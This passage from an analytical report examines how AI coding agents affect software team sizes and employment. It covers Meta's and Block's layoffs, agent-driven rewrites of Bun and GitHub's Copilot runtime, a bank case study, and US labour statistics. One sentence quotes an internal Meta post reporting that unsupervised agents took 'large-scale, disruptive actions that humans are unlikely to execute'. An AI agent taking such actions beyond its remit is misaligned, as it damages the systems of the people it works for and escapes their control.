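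Some later coverage dropped these limits. The headline of Orosz's *The Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for software engineers, was that Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60%. Orosz also guessed that the company had planned to lay off 30–40% of all staff, but the internal projection that Reuters found was for cuts of about 25% or more.

Because Meta cancelled the second round, nobody knows how teams 60% smaller would have performed. According to Orosz, infrastructure and product teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to AI training work, on top of the layoffs, which left some teams 30–40% smaller and struggling with their workload. The engineers who moved still worked for Meta, so these teams shrank much more than the company did.

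Orosz also spoke to teams that had lost the engineers with critical knowledge of their systems. Losing those people suddenly would have hurt any team, with or without AI, so the episode is stronger evidence against abrupt reorganisation than against small teams. Meta later let some of the engineers return.

### What Meta's internal figures imply

Internal posts from the first half of 2026 compared Meta's software work with that of a year earlier. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, gave the figures for code and features in June.

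| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| New or upgraded features that reached users | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time spent on those incidents | +70% |

If the number of engineers stayed the same, each delivered 36% more features. By the headcount identity, Meta could then have delivered as many features as before with about 26% fewer engineers (1 − 1/1.36 ≈ 0.26). A 60% cut would have required a 150% gain in features per engineer. Measuring output by code changes instead would have implied that Meta could cut 69% of its engineers (1 − 1/3.2 ≈ 0.69), more than in the most drastic scenario.

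The 26% is uncertain because the figures are company totals and the number of engineers may have changed. If Meta had 10% more engineers than a year earlier, output per engineer rose by only 24%, enough for a 19% cut. If it had 10% fewer, output per engineer rose by 51%, enough for a 34% cut. Some of the growth in features might also have happened without AI. The count is also a poor measure of value, since a new button and a new product may each count as one feature.

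Several things could explain why code changes grew so much faster than features. The code-change figure includes work on internal platforms and infrastructure that users don't see, some of which may lead to better products later. Agents may also have made many small changes or repaired their own mistakes. Employees had reasons to inflate the count too. Particle's *Meta Accelerates AI Pivot With Training, Coding Targets and New 'Pod' Roles*, a news aggregator's summary of leaked documents, reports a target for 65% of engineers to write more than three-quarters of their code with AI. The summary is weak evidence, but the target would fit with the competition over token use at Meta.

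The reorganisation may also have slowed the work. In Meta's half-year staff survey, favourable responses fell from 74% to 55%, and people who expect to lose their jobs may put less effort into new features. If so, the 36% understates what the same tools could do in a more stable company.

We can't tell from the figures how well the pods worked. LeadDev's *Meta tried to shrink engineering teams around AI* (2026) states that pods "boosted code changes 220%", but Bosworth's figure was not limited to units with pods. At least 11 units had adopted pods by June, and comparing them with similar units that hadn't would be more informative.

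Incidents rose, but incidents per code change fell by 56% (1.4 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 0.44), and incidents per feature hardly changed (1.4 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 1.03). The average incident took 21% more time (1.7 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.21), perhaps because engineers found it harder to diagnose faults in code they had not written, or because the colleagues who understood it had moved. The layoffs can't explain all of these problems, because infrastructure teams reported warning signs in March. An April post said that unsupervised agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

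Peter Bell, who is writing a book about AI in engineering, told LeadDev that companies adopting AI agents should shrink teams near the end of the process, after small experiments have shown which tasks agents can safely take over. He favours teams of five to eight people, partly because several engineers with agents can easily produce more simultaneous changes than a team can manage. This range is his expert opinion, not the result of a trial of different team sizes.

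### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Very small teams have done best at rewriting a working program in another programming language. One such program is Bun, which runs and packages JavaScript code and has over 22 million monthly downloads. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing it. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 to port 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026.

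Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from one language to the other, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He tested the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude were working at once. At least two other copies checked each copy's code for faults, without seeing the reasoning behind it. Sumner monitored the output, and when something went wrong he usually changed the copies' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, early on the copies kept interfering with one another's unsaved work, so he banned the commands responsible.

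The task suited agents because Bun already had a test suite that made more than a million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so Sumner could run them unchanged on the new version, and agents could check without human help whether it behaved like the old one. He merged the new code after every test passed on all six platforms.

The 11 days don't include a good deal of work done after that merge. The team fixed 19 known faults that the rewrite had introduced and ran 11 rounds of security review with AI. People also reviewed fixes that Claude proposed after further automated testing. The new version reached ordinary users. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun in the copy of Claude Code on his computer.

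The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would cost $540,000 at $15,000 a month each. But his team would never have spent a year on a rewrite while bugs and new features waited. He says the realistic alternative was "to do nothing", so the project added software work rather than replacing engineers.

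Sumner is also an unusual engineer. He wrote the first version of Bun himself in a year, before language models could help. A company that gave the same tools to a randomly chosen engineer would be unlikely to get the same result.

### GitHub's rewrite and the people behind it

GitHub did a larger but less hurried rewrite, moving the software that runs Copilot's agents from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, a senior engineer at Microsoft, led the work and says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports his estimate that it cost about $120,000 in tokens and took three weeks of his own time, spread over three and a half months. He thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

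GitHub advertised this as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026) says in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that this is true only in a narrow sense, and admits having used a similar headline. Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections that let other programs use the new software. The three-week figure excludes their time, so it doesn't show how much labour was saved.

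The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the work, which let colleagues keep working and made errors easier to trace. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, an average of roughly 6,250 lines each. Jovanović points out that no human read all the new code. The engineers had to rely heavily on automated tests, as Sumner did.

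Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the old program serves as a specification, although agents can miss behaviour that nobody documented. A new product is harder to check because tests can't show whether a feature should exist. In Brooks's terms, people had already done much of the essential work on Bun and Copilot, and the agents did a large amount of accidental work.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that estimates of the years saved matter little, because companies rarely attempted such projects by hand. One exception was Sentry, where around ten engineers took a year and a half to convert 95,000 lines of code from JavaScript to TypeScript.

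A Microsoft job advertisement set the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". The blog post *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* admires the goal but calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise a system of several million lines in months. At Sumner's pace, a 30-day month would produce about 1.5 million lines, so speed alone is no longer a convincing objection. The criticism is still reasonable for an old government or banking system that has few tests and relies on rules nobody wrote down.

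Small teams can also build new software. Three engineers at OpenAI started with an empty repository and used the company's Codex agent to produce about a million lines of code in five months, merging roughly 1,500 pull requests. But OpenAI sells Codex, and agents can inflate counts of lines and pull requests more easily than other measures.

### One engineer in place of four at a bank

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. In August and September 2025, one senior engineer, working as a "one-person squad", built a digital signature service for people without an account. The bank had planned for four people to take six three-week sprints. The engineer finished in three.

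Four AI agents divided the work. One turned business needs into requirements, one wrote detailed specifications after reading the project's nine code repositories, and two wrote code. The engineer closely reviewed code that contained business rules and left routine infrastructure to an agent working alone. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI's code at the first review without structural changes. Later checks found one defect before release, and none appeared afterwards.

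The plan allotted 72 person-weeks and the work took nine, an eightfold gain. But the plan allowed more time than the team's past pace implied. Four engineers had previously delivered four or five features in four sprints, so five features would have taken them about 48 to 60 person-weeks. Compared with that pace, the gain was between five- and sevenfold, and the project took 25–40% less time, rather than the 50% less implied by the plan. That is still a very large improvement, although the earlier features may have differed in difficulty from the new ones.

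The paper reports that effort per unit of complexity fell from 8.93 hours to 2.2, which is a 75% reduction, but calls it 51%. It also gives 2.2 as the number of units completed per hour, which would mean each unit took less than half an hour. An AI tool assigned the complexity units and tended to score front-end work higher, so the person-weeks are easier to interpret.

The count of "one person" excludes the accessibility specialist who signed off each feature and the human reviewer who tested the software before release. The average lead time stayed between 15 and 20 days even as the engineer completed more work. Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute the steady lead time to approvals and handovers. The engineer had eight years' experience, four of them at the bank, and collected the data for the study.

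The researchers are more cautious than their title suggests. They think extra people add less when the work is well specified and the engineer already knows the field. They would add people where the product is uncertain, where mistakes could do wide damage, or where someone has to maintain the system for years. They also warn that a project can stall if its only engineer leaves. They prefer two engineers with a part-time product strategist, but they haven't tested this arrangement. If one strategist served four such pairs, each project would need 2.25 people instead of four, a reduction of 44%.

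| Project | People who did or checked the work | Time | AI cost | Estimate or plan without AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Sumner, then colleagues after the merge | 11 days to merge | About $165,000 | Three engineers for a year | Sumner |
| Copilot runtime | Toub and teammates | 3.5 months | About $120,000 | A team for one or two years | Engineer's Codex |
| Signature service | One engineer, plus specialists who tested it | Nine weeks | R$5,000–7,000 | Four people for 18 weeks | Vilas Boas and colleagues |

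Such projects probably look more typical than they are, because companies have little reason to publish long accounts of similar attempts that failed. The cases prove that one engineer can sometimes do a team's work, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

Running more agents can also increase the need for coordination. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Amazon's coding product Kiro, said in *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) that an engineer on her team may have as many as 50 agents running. Without planning, she said, an agent can produce code that works well in one place but is "not great for everyone else". A single engineer on an independent project can avoid much of this problem, but ten engineers running 50 agents each on the same product can't.

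### Block's layoffs

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, cut a larger share of its staff than Meta did. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees. In a letter to shareholders quoted by Kurtenbach (2026), he wrote that "intelligence tools" had changed how to build and run a company. After a 40% cut, each remaining employee has to produce 67% more to keep output the same.

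Block had reasons other than AI to cut staff. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that the company had been restructuring since 2024 as its share price lagged. On 7 February, less than three weeks before Dorsey's letter, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported a smaller round of cuts, of up to 10%. AI tools can't have improved enough in those weeks to explain the jump from 10% to 40%, though Block may already have been preparing the larger cut.

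DL News' *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring* reports that Block's revenue was growing, so falling sales are a less likely cause of the cuts. Dorsey predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year, a forecast that can be checked in February 2027.

In March Block rehired about four of the people it had laid off, some of them in engineering. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reports that one rehired employee said Block had called the layoff a clerical error. They were about 0.1% of those laid off, so the rehiring is hardly evidence that Block regretted the cuts. Meta changed course much more clearly when it dropped its second round of layoffs.

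Block's finance chief told Fortune (2026) that the company had no hard cap on headcount and expected to keep hiring in sales and AI-focused engineering.

Block went from over 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000, and Meta had 75,472 at the end of June, including about 8,000 who were leaving. These totals are weak evidence about engineering jobs because they also include recruiters, salespeople and everyone else. Salesforce is a more useful example, because Benioff has said that its engineering headcount stayed mostly flat at about 15,000. A forecast about engineering jobs needs to be checked against the number of engineers, preferably from staff records.

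### Why a stated reason proves little

Block's shares rose more than 20% in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have welcomed the lower costs, the AI explanation or both, but other executives will have noticed that presenting a layoff as a bet on AI can raise a company's share price. Some executives may sincerely believe that AI justifies their layoffs and still be wrong, because they are cutting jobs before the expected gains have arrived. Project OT would have been an example if Meta had carried it out in full.

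The same problem affects the best-known count of AI layoffs. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tallies the reasons employers give when they announce job cuts. In 2025, employers cited AI for about 55,000 of 1.2 million announced cuts, or under 5%. The tally covers every occupation, so software engineers made up only some of those 55,000.

The true number of jobs that AI replaced could be lower or higher than the tally. One letter like Dorsey's can add 4,000 to the count even if overhiring caused half of the cuts. But a company that stops replacing engineers who leave has no layoff to announce, and one that fears a public backlash may not mention AI. The tally is useful for tracking how often employers blame AI, but it doesn't show how many jobs AI replaced.

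### How to tell the causes apart

Each explanation for a layoff predicts something that outsiders could check if a company opened its records.

| Explanation | What the records should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaced the work | Agents took over specific tasks before the cuts, and quality held up for at least a year afterwards | The company dropped the work or gave it to contractors |
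| Cost cutting | Similar cuts in departments that barely use AI | Cuts mainly where output per worker had risen |
| Earlier overhiring | The deepest cuts in teams that grew fastest during the boom | Equally deep cuts in teams that never expanded |
| Paying for data centres | Managers set savings targets after raising the budget for chips and buildings | Similar cuts at companies with no such spending |

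Meta described Project OT partly as a cost-cutting effort. It plans to spend at least $130 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which analysts expect to use up its operating cash for the year. If each of the 8,000 people it laid off cost $400,000 a year (an invented figure), the layoffs would save $3.2 billion a year, or about 2.5% of that spending. They might still reassure investors who think Meta spends too much. According to TechSpot, Meta also intended to use some of the savings to offer large pay packages to top AI engineers.

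For Block, the most useful evidence would be what happened to the work of the people who left. If the company still releases as many features a year later, with no more outages and no extra contractors, AI becomes a much better explanation for the cuts. Overhiring could produce some of the same results, because an overstaffed company can also cut staff without losing output. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare teams at Block that used agents heavily with teams that had grown just as fast but used them little.

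## Employment and hiring figures for software developers

A developer who leaves Block may start at another company a month later, so company cases can't show whether the occupation is shrinking. National figures can, but the American ones differ on how many software developers there are and whether the number has grown.

### Where the figures come from

| Source | Who supplies the information | Strength | Weakness |
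|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey | People whom government interviewers ask about their work each month | Covers the self-employed and people at tiny new companies | Samples few developers each month, so the count is noisy |
| Employer survey | Businesses, which report how many people they employ in each occupation | Large sample | Published figures average three years of surveys, so they react slowly |
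| Payroll records | Companies that process wages for employers | Monthly, with each worker's age | Covers only the processor's customers |
| Job postings | Employers' advertisements | Available almost at once | An employer can advertise a job and never fill it |
| Professional profiles | Workers' own pages on networking sites | Records moves between companies | Misses people who have no page or don't update it |

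*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) counts 2.5 million American software developers in February 2026. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, which uses Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures, gives 1.69 million for 2024. The BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives 1.91 million for 2025, but this includes software testers.

The gap probably depends on whether the worker or the employer names the job. Bessen's figures imply about 2.1 million developers in 2022, which is close to the household survey's count. Developers made up 1.37% of workers in that survey in 2022, or about 2.2 million people, according to Crane and Soto (2026), *AI and Coder Employment*. A worker who tells a survey interviewer that she develops software may appear in her employer's records as a systems analyst. Self-employment can't explain the difference,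 because the official figures include it too.

Payroll records differ from the household survey in trend as well as level. ADP Research, part of the largest American payroll processor, found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. In the household survey, jobs that involve a lot of coding grew by almost 5% a year for most of that time. The growth may have happened among the self-employed and at companies that use other payroll services, which ADP's records leave out, but the household survey is too noisy to prove it.

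### Fewer programmers and more developers

US government statisticians count computer programmers and software developers as separate occupations. Roughly, programmers write and test code to somebody else's design, while developers also design the software. A widely quoted figure, a 27.5% fall in the number of American programmers between 2023 and 2025, therefore leaves out developers, though many readers took it to mean that more than a quarter of all coding jobs had gone.

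Programmers are a much smaller group than developers. Crane and Soto put them at 0.29% of workers in 2022, or about 455,000 people. A 27.5% fall would mean 125,000 fewer programmers, less than a third of the increase of 400,000 developers in Bessen's figures. Total employment in the two occupations would still have grown by about a tenth.

Some of those programmers may have kept their jobs and changed their titles, as some probably did when the count fell after 2000. The official task list for developers mostly covers work such as designing software and meeting clients, but Crane and Soto found that people with the title describe a lot of hands-on coding, so their work overlaps with that of programmers.

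AI might still be replacing the narrower job first. But a change of job titles could also explain the 27.5% figure, so it is weak evidence about coding jobs as a whole. News reports also use 27.5% for a different measure, the gap between current software job listings and their pre-pandemic level, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Bessen's report and the Federal Reserve study

Bessen finds that the number of developers has grown by over 400,000 since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He also estimates output per developer by dividing the inflation-adjusted value of American software by the number of developers. It grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. He treats the faster growth as suggestive because three years is a short period. The estimate also depends on his count of developers, which comes from a household survey. If the number of developers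 grew more slowly than the survey suggests, output per developer rose faster than he estimates.

Output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025 while the number of developers grew. Bessen therefore finds it hard to see why a "mere 50 percent improvement" from AI would not also add jobs. But at the average pace of those 22 years, a 50% gain would take about ten years. If coding agents deliver it in two or three, companies could cut staff before customers find uses for the extra software.

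Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, asked whether employment growth among "coders" changed after ChatGPT's release. They define coders as people in occupations where programming skill scores at least 2.76 on an official importance scale from 1 to 5. The group includes web developers, database administrators and some scientists. It made up 3.7% of workers in 2022, or about 5.8 million people.

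They used an event study, which compares a trend before and after a particular date. In simplified form, they fitted this equation to monthly data:

log(coders) = *a* + *b* × after + *c* × *t* + *d* × after × *t*

Here *t* is time in years, and "after" is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on. The yearly growth rate before ChatGPT is *c*, *b* allows for a sudden jump, and *d* is the change in the growth rate. Coder employment grew by 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards, a slowdown of 3.9 percentage points.

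The slowdown might have come from the industries that employ coders. If software companies hire fewer people of every kind, they will hire fewer coders even if AI has no effect. Crane and Soto therefore estimated how many coders there would be if their number had grown as fast as the rest of the workforce in each industry. Suppose half of all coders work at banks, where the number of other staff grows by 2%, and half at software companies, where it grows by 4%. At those rates, the number of coders would grow by 3%. If it grows by only 1%, the missing two percentage points are specific to coders.

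With this control, the slowdown was 3.2 percentage points a year. Crane and Soto calculate that without the slowdown, there would have been about 500,000 more coding jobs after three years. They don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, because many of the people affected would have found other work, and AI may have raised demand for labour elsewhere.

The two studies are compatible because they use different baselines. Growth of 1% a year adds about 175,000 coders in three years, but the total can still be 500,000 below the counterfactual. Similarly, the number of American bank tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980, after cash machines spread, but Crane and Soto find that it would have grown dramatically if tellers had kept their share of bank staff.

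| | Bessen | Crane and Soto |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | Software developers | Everyone in coding-intensive occupations |
| Number | 2.5 million in February 2026 | About 5.8 million in November 2022 |
| Change since ChatGPT | Over 400,000 more | Growth of about 1% a year |
| Baseline | The number in 2022 | The earlier trend, adjusted for growth in each industry |
| Result | Above the baseline | Growth about 3 percentage points a year below it |

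The studies also use different definitions. If both use the household survey, and developers gained 400,000 jobs while all coders gained about 175,000, the other coding occupations must have lost about 225,000 jobs. This rough calculation suggests that part of the growth in developers came from people who used to have other titles.

### How far to trust the assumed trend

*d* measures the effect of AI only if growth would otherwise have continued at its earlier pace. Crane and Soto point out that coder employment grew steadily before the pandemic and had returned to that trend by late 2022. But total private employment grew by only 1.3% a year before ChatGPT, and no occupation can outgrow the workforce by that much forever, so coder employment growth would eventually have slowed even without AI.

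Crane and Soto ran the same test on the jobs least exposed to AI, where ChatGPT should have made little difference, and mostly found no change. The slowdown among coders remained when they left out the pandemic, the years 2022 and 2023, or software developers themselves. The result depended more on how they defined a coder. When they made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, roughly half of the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

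The timing doesn't point clearly to ChatGPT either. A test for breaks in the trend found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. The gap between coders and their counterfactual became wide only in mid-2024. Crane and Soto find the later date plausible, since managers would have needed time to see what the tools could do.

A larger problem is that the household and employer surveys show different employment trends for the industries as a whole. In industries where at least a tenth of workers are coders, the regression results imply that the counterfactual kept growing by almost 6% a year after ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto also report employer figures for a similar group of industries, where total employment fell by 1% a year. The counterfactual leaves out coders and the two lists of industries differ slightly, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap. If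 the employer figures are more accurate, some of the slowdown that the study attributes to coders affected their whole industry. The estimate of 3 percentage points is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

### Young developers

The evidence that AI is reducing employment is strongest for people starting their careers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% "from 2024", citing Stanford University's AI Index. That starting date is probably wrong, because the newsletter writer Sivan reports a 20% fall in the same group between October 2022 and July 2025, citing a Stanford study of ADP's payroll records.

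*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the latest version of that study, follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026, at companies that were in ADP's records throughout. Its main figure of 19% is similar to the figure for young developers, but it measures a shortfall in employment rather than a fall over time, and it covers all occupations with high exposure to AI, including customer service and accounting.

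Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The shortfall is:

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Young people's employment in the exposed occupations fell to 89% of its 2022 level. It would have risen to 110% if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

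The total number of software developers can grow even when employment among the youngest falls sharply. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the payroll sample in November 2022. If their share among developers was similar, a 20% fall in their number would reduce the total by only 1.5%, and modest growth among older developers would more than offset that.

The gap arose because companies hired fewer young people, not because more young people lost their jobs. After 2022, young people became less likely to leave their employers, and the drop was no smaller in jobs highly exposed to AI than in those barely exposed. This fits Raymond and Dillon's finding that companies that got Copilot early hired less without a detectable change in headcount.

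### Controls, critics and the latest update

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, and tested how other differences between them affected the result. Without controls, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The gap barely changed when they controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and narrowed to 15 points when they controlled for remote work. Dropping all computer occupations made almost no difference, so the pattern extends well beyond software.

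The estimate changed most when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, which halved it to 9 percentage points. The payroll records aren't enough to determine which estimate is better. The smaller one is better if the pandemic damaged graduates' education or the job market for them in general. The larger one is better if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university, because controlling for education would then remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

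One result has weakened since the first version of the study in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations within the same company, so that a bad year for one employer would not distort the result. In the first version, young people's employment was about 11% lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. After they improved how they matched job titles to occupations and added newer data, the same method gave a gap of about 5%, which could be due to chance.

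The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national pattern. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers is 13 percentage points in the payroll sample and 2 points in a large government household survey, with a 95% confidence interval for the survey from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher. But in professional, information and financial services, which include most software companies, the gap is 23 points in the payroll sample and 21 in the survey. The payroll figures are therefore probably a better guide to software than to the whole economy.

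*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), calls the timing of the decline surprising because AI could do so little in 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the payroll figures every month in its *Canaries dashboard*, accepts much of this criticism. With the fullest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and the Lab thinks causes other than AI probably explain the earlier part of it.

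The shortfall has continued to grow, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The dashboard's update of 21 October 2026 reports large declines among developers aged 22 to 25, smaller declines in the next-youngest groups, and growth among older developers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary from August, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

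### Other reasons for weak hiring

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The increase hurt software companies that relied on investors' money or expected most of their profits years later. SIEPR cites two papers which found that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the rate rise but before ChatGPT, so interest rates explain the start of the slump better than AI does. They explain its later course less well, because rates stabilised and then fell while the gap for young workers kept widening. Controlling for interest rates can't completely rule them out as a cause, because the available measure mainly captures their effect on goods-producing industries.

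Software companies had also hired very quickly during the pandemic. Crane and Soto report these yearly growth rates from the employer survey:

| Industry | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private employment | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Coder-intensive industries | 3.8% | 4.7% | −1.0% |
| Software publishing | 8.8% | 10.4% | 0.1% |

By July 2025, employment in the coder-intensive industries was about on its pre-pandemic trend. Overhiring and its correction could therefore explain total employment in these industries. They explain less well why coders fell behind their colleagues, unless companies had overhired coders in particular.

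Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020. By November 2022 it was back near its 2018–19 level, and it has since fallen by another 17 points. If the decline were only a correction of the boom, it should have stopped around November 2022.

A tax change made American developers more expensive from 2022. Companies had been able to deduct research costs, including most developers' salaries, in the year they incurred them, but now had to spread the deduction over five years. A profitable company that spent $10 million on developers could deduct at most $2 million of it in the first year. At a tax rate of 21%, its tax bill that year rose by at least $1.68 million, though it would recover the money later.

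Crane and Soto cite one study that found the tax change reduced research spending and another, with a broader sample, that found no fall in companies' own research. The slowdown for coders was about as large in industries that employ few of them, where the tax change should have mattered less. The change also applied to salaries at every age, so it can't easily explain why young developers did so much worse than older ones.

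Offshoring is harder to rule out. If a company closes a job in Seattle and opens one in Bangalore, American employment falls even if AI has done none of the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at jobs that people can't do remotely and that are therefore hard to move abroad, such as bank teller and receptionist. Young people did worse in the jobs more exposed to AI within this group too, so offshoring doesn't explain the whole pattern. But developers can easily work remotely, so the test doesn't apply to them.

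Remote work may also have harmed young people because beginners learn less when they rarely see their colleagues. Lambert and Schindler, using professional profiles and job postings, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they controlled for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on payroll records and found that the link with AI remained, while the link with remote work mostly disappeared. The results differ more because of the data than the statistical method, and neither dataset represents the whole country.

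Interest rates and overhiring probably explain most of the fall in 2022 and 2023. AI is a plausible partial cause of young developers' difficulties since 2024, but no study yet gives a reliable estimate of how much it has contributed. As with the early adopters of Copilot, employers may be reacting partly to what they expect AI to do.

### Job openings up to November 2026

Listings for software developers on the job site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, then stayed mostly flat, according to Crane and Soto. Tech Times UK reports that they rose by almost 15% from late February 2025 to October 2026, while listings for all jobs fell by 7%. Developer listings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

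The recovery mostly benefited experienced people. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth in software listings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37% of the growth, and many of these were presumably also senior roles.

More recent figures suggest the recovery has stalled. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Engineering openings grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% in the year to November 2026. They rose early in 2026, but by November had fallen below their March level.

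Rachitsky also uses professional profiles to count people who started new jobs. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half of the 239,000 they hired at the 2022 peak. Hiring has fallen every year since that peak. These figures end in April, so they can't show whether the later stall in openings affected hiring.

Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen by 44% while hiring has fallen by 17%. Rachitsky concludes that companies find it harder to recruit great engineers. But the figure for openings is worldwide and the one for hiring covers only the United States, so the same gap could appear if companies moved recruitment abroad. Employers may also be advertising more jobs that they don't seriously intend to fill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research which found that AI can cause this by making advertisements easier to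 write.

Bessen counts 400,000 extra developers, or more than 120,000 a year. The profiles show only 113,000 hires a year, and some of those hires must have replaced people who left. If Bessen's count is right, either the profiles miss many hires or many people became developers by changing title. The profiles are therefore more useful for the trend in hiring than for the total.

Openings for technology recruiters have risen by nearly 300% since mid-2023, according to Rachitsky. This points towards a recovery in hiring, because companies usually take on recruiters before they hire other people. But the evidence is indirect, since recruiters could equally be looking for salespeople or staff to build data centres.

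### The official projection

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, an increase of 185,400 jobs. Its *Employment Projections* (2026), released on 27 August, forecasts total employment growth of 3.5% over the same period.

This is less optimistic than the previous projection. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* still gave growth of 15.8% for developers alone. The new figure includes testers, but they are too few to explain the difference. Even if the number of testers had not grown, the old rate for developers would have meant growth of about 14% for the combined group. The BLS expects the number of programmers to fall by 7.3% by 2035, according to Wagedex, a website that republishes official job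 statistics.

In these projections, the BLS expects AI to increase demand for computer specialists who build and run AI systems, and to reduce demand for workers it makes more productive, such as customer service representatives. In *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), which explains an earlier round, the agency looked mainly at tasks that generative AI could replicate "in its current form". This approach will miss work that AI can't do now but may be able to do in 2030.

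BLS projections describe what could happen under stated assumptions and aren't intended as forecasts, according to presentation slides on the National Academies website. The BLS's methods suit gradual change rather than "extremely rapid structural change". The length of the software tasks that AI agents can finish has been doubling every few months, so the 10% figure is a reasonable estimate only if companies adapt slowly.

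With the new projections, the BLS also began to classify occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI can assist with or complete, compared with other occupations. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, including web developers, are in the highest category. High exposure is not a prediction of job losses, and the BLS expects many exposed occupations to grow.

### Evidence from Denmark and Britain

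American interest rates, tax rules and hiring habits affect all of these figures, so evidence from other countries is a useful check. SIEPR describes a large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to records of their employers. The study found that AI changed the tasks people did and how they spent their time, but had no measurable effect on their employment, hours or earnings.

This design has an advantage over the American studies because the researchers knew who was using AI and didn't have to infer it from occupations. The study is good evidence that early chat tools did not quickly destroy jobs in Denmark. But it is weak evidence about developers in 2026, because it dates from 2025, before most companies had experience with coding agents, and covers many kinds of office work.

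A British study that SIEPR also cites found that companies began hiring fewer young people in AI-exposed jobs in 2022. The American tax change can't explain a decline in Britain. But interest rates rose there too, and British technology companies had also grown quickly during the pandemic, so the result doesn't show that AI was responsible.

### Why these figures say little about team size

None of these sources records team size. The United States could have 2.5 million developers in 250,000 teams of ten or in 500,000 teams of five, and the surveys, payroll records and job postings would look the same. The fall in junior hiring doesn't show whether teams have shrunk either, because a team that would once have hired a graduate may now have hired a senior engineer instead, or no one.

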